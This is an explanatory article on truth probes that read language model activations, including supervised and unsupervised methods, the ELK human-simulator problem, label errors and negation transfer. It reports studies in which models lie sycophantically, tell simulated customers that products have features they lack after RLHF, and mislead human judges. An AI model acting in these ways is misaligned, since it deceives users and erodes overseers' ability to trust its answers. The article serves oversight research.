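# Supervised and unsupervised methods for reading truth from language model activations as a route to scalable oversight

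## What a truth probe reads and where labels enter

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and returns a score for whether a statement is true. It leaves the model unchanged. Its appeal is that it does not depend on the model's own answer, since a model can output falsehoods while its internal activity still separates true statements from false ones. Supervised probes learn from examples that people have labelled true or false, while unsupervised probes learn from properties that truth should have, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

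Much of the interest in truth probes comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge unaided. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes several approaches, including giving human graders AI assistants, having AIs debate before a human judge, and searching a model's internals for patterns that track the truth even when its output misleads. Truth probes take the last approach. A supervisor who cannot check a long piece of code could use a probe to see whether the model internally represents its claim "this code is safe" as false. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the supervisor or the model, as long as it makes different errors. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*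 (2025), FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, sketches a more ambitious use. Supervisors would ask the model whether it answered as a fully informed user would want, fill in "yes" as its reply, and check whether a lie detector flags that reply. FAR.AI adds that the research "is not there yet".

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list has 4,096 entries in GPT-J, one of the models examined in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* (Roger, 2023). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) describes the list as a summary of the text so far, updated layer by layer. Most truth probes therefore read it at the last token, where the statement is complete.

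A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the bias. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and a probe had weights (1.5, 0.5) and bias −0.5. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (2, −1), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the sigmoid turns 2 into a score of 0.88. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (−1, 1), the total is −1.5 and the score is 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving along this direction changes the score, while moving at right angles to it does not. When true and false statements separate along such a direction,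 researchers call it a truth direction. Reversing the signs of both weights and the bias gives 0.12 for France and 0.82 for Spain, so the probe separates the statements equally well but gives the false one the higher score.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to Alain and Bengio, who in 2018 trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks, and credits Azaria and Mitchell with applying it to the truthfulness of language models in 2023. The formula is the same whatever a probe measures, so the data and training objective have to make it a truth probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) use the formula in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to look for truth without labels. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits it to labelled examples of a model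 caving in to its user.

### True, represented, said

A probe's score might track what is true, what the model internally represents as true, or what the model says. These usually coincide on easy questions, so we can't tell from easy training data which one the probe tracks. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe trained on questions the model answers correctly could have learned either the correct answer or "what the model will output".

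A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer to agree with a user. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, illustrate this with a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is helium. The model picks helium when given only the question, but switches to hydrogen when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)" (hydrogen). This is common, at least in small models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average.

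The truth is helium and the output is hydrogen, but what the model represents at that moment is disputed. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve openly available models and found that the same few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) respond to false statements both in isolation and when a user is insisting on them. Switching those heads off in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of giving in to the user from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed. Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway. By contrast, Wang and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into a provisional answer and found that a strong preference for the correct answer never formed when the prompt included the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues found that the heads that fetch the answer encode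 the user's wrong answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe was fitted to the model Qwen2.5-7B at its first answer and then frozen. After the user spoke again, the probe followed whichever answer the model kept.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles imply. Detecting that something is wrong with "hydrogen" is different from representing "helium", so the absence of "helium" where the output takes shape does not rule out an error signal elsewhere. The disagreement still matters for recovering the correct answer from a sycophantic model, because a probe in the wrong place will read the user's opinion instead.

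Role-play gives a cleaner case of a model's statements changing while its internal representation of truth barely changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 to speak as historical figures. The trained model adopted the figure's identity in 98.4% of test answers. They scored how the model represented falsehoods the figure would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Training raised these scores by only 0.05.

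The representation can also be wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a Llama model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents asserting invented facts, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. For most invented facts short of the most egregious, the probe usually marked the false version as true and the real fact as false. It was arguably reading the model correctly, even though its answers about the world were wrong. A persuasive system prompt had much the same effect on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues report only small shifts for prompted personas, but the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Slocum and colleagues picked, out of 20, the prompt that best convinced the model of a specific fact, whereas a persona prompt describes a character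 and an era.

The middle term, the model's representation, can also be inferred from the model's answers, without reading its activations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to lie, then asks about the same proposition several times without pressure. If the neutral answers agree with each other, they count as the model's belief, and an answer under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. Accuracy is scored separately, so a model can be honest but mistaken. The method assumes that the model answers neutral questions candidly, an assumption that probing is meant to avoid.

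Probing also relies on a weak assumption, that the direction it finds represents the model's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a sentence is to appear in text. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that existing probes fail to generalize in very basic ways and are unlikely to measure beliefs even if models have them.

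A probe that is slightly more accurate than the model's own answers is weak evidence that the model represents the truth but outputs something else. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a common pattern in which a model's answers are about 70% accurate and a probe on the same model reaches perhaps 75%. A different cut-off between the answers could explain nearly all of that gap without any hidden knowledge. Burns and colleagues raised the average accuracy of zero-shot prompting (asking the model directly and reading the answer from its output probabilities) from 62.8% to 67.2% just by moving the cut-off so that both answers came out equally often.

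### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The 0.9 is higher than both false scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than only the 0.3. The true statement therefore scores higher in four of the six true–false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false". With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe classifies three of the five statements correctly. Reversing the probe's sign changes its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.33.

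### Where labels enter

Supervised and unsupervised probes differ in their training objective. Logistic regression, the standard supervised choice, adjusts the weights until statements labelled true score high and statements labelled false score low. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known unsupervised method, completes each question with both "Yes" and "No" and seeks weights that give the two versions confident, opposite scores. If people supply the labels, a supervised probe may learn to predict what a human judge would believe instead of what is true. This failure is known as the human simulator, and avoiding the risk of it is a large part of the case for CCS. But labels can also enter at steps of the procedure other than fitting.

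Labels can enter through the data, before any probe is fitted. Turning "Is 22+59=237?" into a contrast pair takes no knowledge of arithmetic, because one just adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. Whoever writes pairs like Vicidomini's "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" must know which statement is true. Even Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to balance their datasets so that both answers were equally common.

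Vicidomini's fitting step, by contrast, ignores the labels. It takes the difference *d* between the activations of the two sentences in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. Swapping the two sentences turns *d* into −*d*, but the calculation uses only the products $dd^{\top}$, and $(-d)(-d)^{\top} = dd^{\top}$. The method would therefore return the same line even if the true and false labels were scrambled within every pair.

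However, neither this procedure nor CCS determines which end of the line means "true", a problem called the sign ambiguity. Burns and colleagues resolved it by scoring both possibilities on the test set and reporting the better one, though they also outlined a way to settle it without labels, using conjunctions of statements. Choosing the better score adds only one bit of information, but it can raise a useless probe's accuracy from 40% to 60%. Roger allowed the same flip for CCS probes left at their random starting weights, and their accuracy was very high. Trained probes still did better, but by a much smaller margin than a comparison with coin-flipping implies, so Roger recommends random probes as the baseline.

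Labels can also enter through the choice of layer. To measure how much this can inflate a result, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within 45 pairs and reran the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, 200 times. These meaningless labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588 instead of 0.5. The real labels gave 0.938, well above what the search produced by chance. The choice of wording can let labels in too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) presents "The city of Paris is in France" on its own in one condition and beneath a question such as "Is the following correct?" in others. A researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the best score has used labels, whatever the training objective. Such choices can also be made without labels. For example, when a model had two candidate sets of activations, Burns and colleagues generally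 used the one with the lower unsupervised training loss.

Computing AUROC or accuracy requires knowing which items are true, and even then the score can mislead without a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines how well a classifier could do from the wording of the statements alone. On most truth datasets, it would score close to chance. When the training statements compare numbers and the test statements give Spanish–English translations, wording alone scores 0.49 and published truth probes score 0.97. When training uses only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" ones, wording alone scores 0.00 because the surface pattern reverses exactly, and the two published probes score 0.07 and 0.55. The 0.55 looks like guessing but is well above what wording alone would give.

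The table shows how four studies handled these choices for their label-free directions. One of them, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), stress-tests CCS and related methods.

| Study | Fitting the direction | Choosing the "true" side | Choosing the layer | Measuring success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | No labels | Better of two accuracies on the test set | Last layer by default | Labelled test set |
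| Mallen and colleagues | No labels | AUROC on labelled validation data | AUROC on labelled validation data | Labelled test set |
| Canavan and colleagues | No labels | Whichever side gives the higher AUROC | Layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems | Labelled test set |
| Vicidomini | Only that the two sentences differ in truth | One bit from labelled training data | AUROC on labelled training data | Labelled held-out pairs |

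"Unsupervised" is therefore a matter of degree. Every method in the table uses some labels, but fewer than logistic regression would. How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in their test set would not exist for a task beyond human ability. A sign or layer could not be chosen with such answers on that task either. People can still label easy questions, however. In their main test, Mallen and colleagues set the sign on easy questions and used it on hard ones, which works only if the "true" end of the line stays the same as the questions get harder.

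## Why correct labels become scarce as models improve

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) that correct labels on easy questions cannot guarantee that a probe will track the truth on hard ones. Their report, written at the Alignment Research Center, also coined the term "human simulator".

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The argument starts with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery using plans too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. But a plan can produce footage that looks good by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering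 somewhere in its internal computation.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter, with a language model in place of the predictor. People train the reporter on situations they can label with confidence and hope it will also answer honestly in situations they can't judge.

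This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude from them. Their answers agree when the footage is accurate, but if the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Labels can't correct the human simulator in this case, because a labeller who sees the same footage would also write "yes". The two reporters have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on every question that people label correctly, but the human simulator has the lower loss on questions that people get wrong because it reproduces their mistakes.

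Christiano and colleagues consider improving the labels by having the labeller operate the vault and try to fool other people. The labeller then knows what really happened and can label it correctly. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. AI assistants could teach people to recognize more tricks, but a reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the assistants can produce. That reporter would still miss tampering that depends on something no person understands.

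In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and give counterexamples to each of the main families. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the footage. These counterexamples are deliberately worst cases, so they show that a method can fail but not how often it would.

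### Patterned errors and random errors

An example with invented numbers shows how much the kind of labelling error matters. Suppose people label 1,000 computer programs as correct or faulty. They label all 900 easy ones correctly but get 60 of the 100 hard ones wrong, each time approving a program that works on small inputs and fails on large ones. A probe that tracks whether programs are correct agrees with 94% of the labels. A probe that tracks whether programs work on small inputs, which is what the labellers go by, agrees with all of them. Training would favour the second probe. Testing on new labels from the same people would not reveal the problem, because the first probe would again score lower.

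Discarding the hard programs removes the wrong probe's advantage and leaves the two probes tied, since both agree with all 900 remaining labels. Which probe training finds then depends on something other than the labels, such as which property is easier to read from the activations.

Random errors do less harm. Suppose the labellers' 60 mistakes were scattered at random over the 1,000 programs. Nothing about a program would then predict whether its label was wrong, so no probe could expect to agree with more than 94% of new labels, and the truth probe would reach that limit. More labels would average out the random mistakes, but with the patterned error they would only make the wrong rule easier to learn.

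| Labels | Truth probe | Probe for what the labeller would say |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with 60 patterned errors | 94% | 100% |
| The 900 easy ones only | 100% | 100% |
| All 1,000, with 60 errors scattered at random | 94% | 94% (the same answers as the truth probe) |

The mistakes have to be spread evenly across easy and hard programs, though. If all 60 fell at random within the 100 hard programs, most hard labels would be wrong, and a probe that reversed the truth on hard programs would agree with 960 labels, compared with 940 for a probe that tracked the truth on every program.

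*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found a similar pattern among computer science and electronics students who had ten minutes to judge each program. The students typically wrote two or three simple tests. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, but at only 0.49 with whether it was correct. Two students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. A crude imitation of the labeller therefore fitted the labels better than the truth did, and almost as well as another labeller did. Critics have found serious faults in how the study trained its models, but this comparison concerns how people judged finished programs.

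Christiano and colleagues suggest that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn, the rate of patterned errors should be well below one in 10,000. They propose penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people abstain when unsure. In the example, this would turn the table's first row into its second, leaving a tie.

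Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model a system that answers questions and an evaluator that marks the answers. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally gives the answers the evaluator would approve. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method may still produce such a system, provided the method doesn't favor some systems over others that do equally well in training.

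Real training methods are more likely to learn some rules than others that fit the labels equally well, so a probe might still learn truth instead of imitating the labeller. A linear probe can learn only what is readable along a single direction, so it can imitate a labeller only if the model represents what people would say in that form. Language models quite plausibly do, since predicting human writing requires predicting human opinions, including mistaken ones. The theorem does not settle whether a particular model does, but experiments can.

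### Truth labels and belief labels

A supervisor may lack labels for whether a claim is true or for whether the model believes it. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the answer the model considers most probable. Slocum and colleagues tried to train a model to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The truthful answer was 350°F, but if the training worked, the honest answer was 450°F.

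A probe meant to recover correct answers needs labels for what is true, while a lie detector needs labels for what the model believes. Otherwise, honest mistakes would be labeled as lies. People can often look up whether a claim is true, but they can't look up what a model believes, even on easy questions. Researchers have to infer beliefs from a model's answers, as the MASK benchmark does, or build test models whose beliefs they have verified.

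A truth label can sometimes substitute for a belief label. Friedl and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable model with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. On a question that a model certainly knows, such as the capital of France, the truth label is therefore a fair substitute. But on a question that no person can answer, the supervisor has no truth label and usually can't tell whether the model knows the answer, so the belief label is missing too.

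### How reliable expert labels are

In recent physics results, a model correctly solved some problems that the specialists who wrote the answer key had got wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. Its score initially looked lower because several of its answers disagreed with the key. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

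A probe trained on the original key would have learned from labels that marked correct answers as false. The specialists could fix the key because each problem had a definite answer that they could recompute, and because disagreements between the model and the key showed them which answers to check. If the model had made the same error as the key, nothing would have prompted them to check it. Chandra and colleagues do not establish whether the specialists' errors followed a pattern, so the damage to a probe could resemble either the first or the third row of the table.

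Many questions have no answer that can be checked by recomputing it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. To measure agreement, they compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers outside that discussion, so that partners could not raise agreement just by persuading each other. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49%, and it reached 68% only when researchers also reported strong confidence.

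The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so if the researchers share a mistaken taste, they will agree and be wrong, which is another case of patterned error. As with the 900 easy programs, the filtering also leaves the labels on which a human simulator and a truth probe are hardest to tell apart.

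Correct labels were scarce in physics because the model outperformed the labellers. The best model matched experts' preferences on safety proposals only 60% of the time, so the shortage there comes from people disagreeing about the answers rather than from superhuman ability. Better models make this shortage more pressing because they can produce far more proposals than anyone can reliably judge.

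Developers don't always measure how reliable their labels are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training with human feedback, most of which left agreement between labellers out of their methods sections. When researchers do measure agreement, it can be low. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify empty or misleading language in AI answers. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

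### Training for approval

Training can make labels worse by changing the answers that people have to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters reward answers that only look right, training will reward those answers too.

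Liang and colleagues used a small Llama model as the assistant in a simulated shop, where it could see each product's features but the customer could see only the price. Before RLHF, the model told customers that a product had the feature they wanted in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise. After RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, it did so in 67.9%. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's estimated beliefs, taken from its output probabilities on multiple-choice questions, changed much less than its claims. A belief probe would be most useful when a model's claims diverge from its beliefs like this, though the evidence comes from small models and a reward designed around pleasing the customer.

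*RLHS* (2025), which uses the same kind of shop, reports that customers' satisfaction rose throughout such training while their actual benefit fell and eventually became negative. Basing the feedback on simulated consequences of the purchase improved both. Some labels are therefore scarce only when people have to judge, and can be obtained by waiting to see what happens.

Political persuasion offers larger but less direct evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. In one comparison, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion selected each reply from at least 12 candidates. For open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product, since telling a model to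 make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. Participants were reporting their opinions rather than checking answers, so the result applies to labelling only by analogy.

The most direct and most disputed test of this worry comes from Wen and colleagues, who had people judge a model's programs and its answers to questions about long stories, before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People approved 29.6% of the incorrect programs before RLHF and 47.9% after. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had received stories cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. Neither model could learn to prefer correct answers,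 so training could reward only persuasive ones.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their correction narrows the claim, since approval diverged from accuracy when the judge lacked the story, much as it did when the customer couldn't see the product's features. When the story was available, giving correct answers was a good way to win approval. The danger is therefore greatest on questions people cannot check, which are also the questions where a supervisor most needs labels.

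### Where labels stay cheap

In some fields, a machine can check whether an answer is correct. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The check does not depend on how clever the prover was or whether any person could have found the proof. Chandra and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean proof of a long-standing conjecture about percolation. OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes solution with a formal proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof.

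Software tests also provide labels with little human effort, if they cover the cases that matter. The programming problems used by Wen and colleagues come with an average of 34 tests each, enough to catch many programs that would pass the students' two or three tests. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas so that a machine could check physics answers. Even so, two of their questions left conventions open, so the answer key had to allow for more than one choice. A correct number also doesn't guarantee a correct derivation. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, similarly notes that agreement with a numerical result does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. An automatic check can therefore label an answer reliably without showing whether the reasoning behind it is correct.

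The fields where correct labels are easy to get are often not the ones where oversight most needs them. Baig and colleagues note that efforts to automate research concentrate on areas with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software, while much safety research involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not yet exist. A proof assistant cannot check such forecasts. It also cannot label what a model believes, because a verified proof shows that a theorem is true but not whether the model represented it as true.

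A supervised probe could still learn from labels that are easy to get in one field and be useful in another. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization test part of this idea by training on questions people can label and evaluating on harder ones. Moving from verified programs to safety forecasts would be a bigger step, because the subject changes along with the difficulty. A probe that had learned to detect whether a program passes its tests would not work on forecasts, which have no tests to pass.

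## Supervised probes: training on labelled statements and transfer to new ones

A supervised probe learns from statements that people can label, but a supervisor needs it for statements that nobody has labelled. It usually does very well on new statements of the kind it trained on. Transfer to other kinds is harder, because several properties may fit the training labels equally well but differ on those other statements.

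### Two ways to fit a truth direction

Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights, often all zero, and corrects them in proportion to its errors. For each training statement it computes a score *s* between 0 and 1 and compares it with the label *y*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. It then adds a multiple of the activations *h* to the weights *w*:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - s)\,h$$

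The step size η controls how far the weights move. In the earlier example with two activations, "Paris is in France" produces (2, −1) and "Paris is in Spain" produces (−1, 1). With the weights and bias at zero, both statements score 0.5. If the step size is 1, the true statement adds 0.5 × (2, −1) to the weights and the false one adds −0.5 × (−1, 1), which gives (1.5, −1). The scores become 0.98 and 0.08, so the errors are smaller and the next correction will be too. Because the scores never reach exactly 1 and 0, the weights would keep growing, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

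Difference in means needs only one step. It averages the activations of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here that gives (3, −2), which points the same way as (1.5, −1). With equal numbers of true and false statements, the first gradient step of logistic regression from zero weights always points along the difference in means. Later steps can turn away from it, because logistic regression gives the most weight to the statements with the largest remaining errors.

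*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where logistic regression turns away from the direction along which truth varies. In an example of this, truth adds (1, 0) to the activations and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while an unrelated property of the sentence adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). True statements then produce (3, 2) or (−1, −2), and false ones produce (1, 2) or (−3, −2). Difference in means finds (2, 0), the direction along which truth varies, but with a cut-off of zero it classifies only two of the four correctly, because the unrelated property also changes the score. Logistic regression turns towards (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated property and classifies all four correctly. However, adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activations produces exactly those of a true statement, which moving any distance along (1, −1) cannot do.

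A probe that classifies statements more accurately can be less effective at changing a model's output. Marks and Tegmark tested this on Llama 2 models by asking whether Spanish–English translations were true or false and adding a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. With directions fitted to statements about cities and their negations, difference in means reached 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression reached 0.33, although the two classified translations about equally well. However, a strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. A difference-in-means direction fitted only to separate likely from unlikely text reached 0.70, probably because true translations are also the likely ones.

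### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier was a small multilayer neural network trained on affirmative statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists it, as SAPLMA, among the methods that assume nothing about how truth is arranged in activation space. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found the same problem in linear probes trained only on affirmative statements, and largely fixed it by adding negated statements to the training data.

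Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain both results with two directions. After subtracting the average for the topic, they approximate a statement's activations as

$$h = \tau\,\mathbf{g} + \tau\pi\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction **g** always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction **p** does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

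For statements about cities, the product τπ is +1 when the city is in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore have τπ = +1. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, as a property that a probe could detect instead of truth.

Suppose **g** has length 1, **p** has length 2 and the two are at right angles. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction **g** + **p**. It gives an affirmative statement a score of τ(1 + 4) = 5τ and a negated one τ(1 − 4) = −3τ, so it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the **p** terms cancel in the averages and the probe learns **g**.

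| Statement | Activations | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | **g** + **p** | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −**g** − **p** | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | **g** − **p** | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −**g** + **p** | 3 | −1 |

Adding a few negated statements to the training set would not fix the difference-in-means probe. If 90% of the training statements were affirmative, the probe's direction would be **g** + 0.8**p**, and true negated statements would score 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. In this example, the probe classifies negated statements correctly only if the affirmative share is below 62.5%. Logistic regression handles an unbalanced mixture better because its errors on the few negated statements keep pulling the weights towards **g**.

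Bürger and colleagues estimated two directions in Llama 3 8B, one general and one polarity-sensitive, using least squares to find the pair that best reconstructed the activations. They trained on all topics but one and tested on the one left out. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while the polarity-sensitive direction got nearly every negated statement wrong. The same structure appeared in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. A classifier built on these directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies the model produced in more realistic scenarios.

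### The result depends on the layer

The lengths 1 and 2 were invented, but the algebra holds for any lengths. A probe trained only on affirmative statements gives negated statements the score τ(|**g**|² − |**p**|²), so it transfers to them when **g** is longer than **p** and swaps true and false when **g** is shorter. Which vector is longer changes as a model processes the text.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured this across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, then became high in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%, close to the four-to-one ratio in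 the worked example. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. At the same layer of the closely related Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues found that their affirmative-only direction failed to separate true from false negated statements, as the formula predicts when the two lengths are equal.

The two-direction picture may therefore describe a stage of processing. The model plausibly links Paris with France first and applies "not" some layers later. Testing a probe only on the kind of statements it was trained on would not reveal the problem, since a layer-4 probe passes that test but misclassifies almost every negation.

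The best layer also depends on the task. Probes could read truth in early layers for simple facts and for conjunctions of two facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for claims about how many of five cities are in a country. Adding a question to the prompt about whether the statement was correct made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But the question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts when the question was included, and transferred only weakly without it. These experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

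### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth rather than the grammar. They collected five types of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
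- ethical, where the model's reply says whether a described action is wrong

Researchers trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using activations averaged over each reply. Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on held-out examples from its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the other four.

Two kinds of lie were exceptions to the pattern. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. Each lie had an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone could not distinguish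 the lie from the honest answer. For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement follows this instruction, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies.

Probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55 on these lies. The sycophancy result is a clear failure for a lie detector, but whether the expectation-inverted result is a failure depends on what the probe is for. A score of 0.55 on that set is far from both the near 0 expected of a probe that tracked only literal truth, which would rank every "lie" above every "honest" statement, and the near 1 expected of a probe that tracked compliance with the user's request. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types, as one would expect if it had partly learned to score false statements high.

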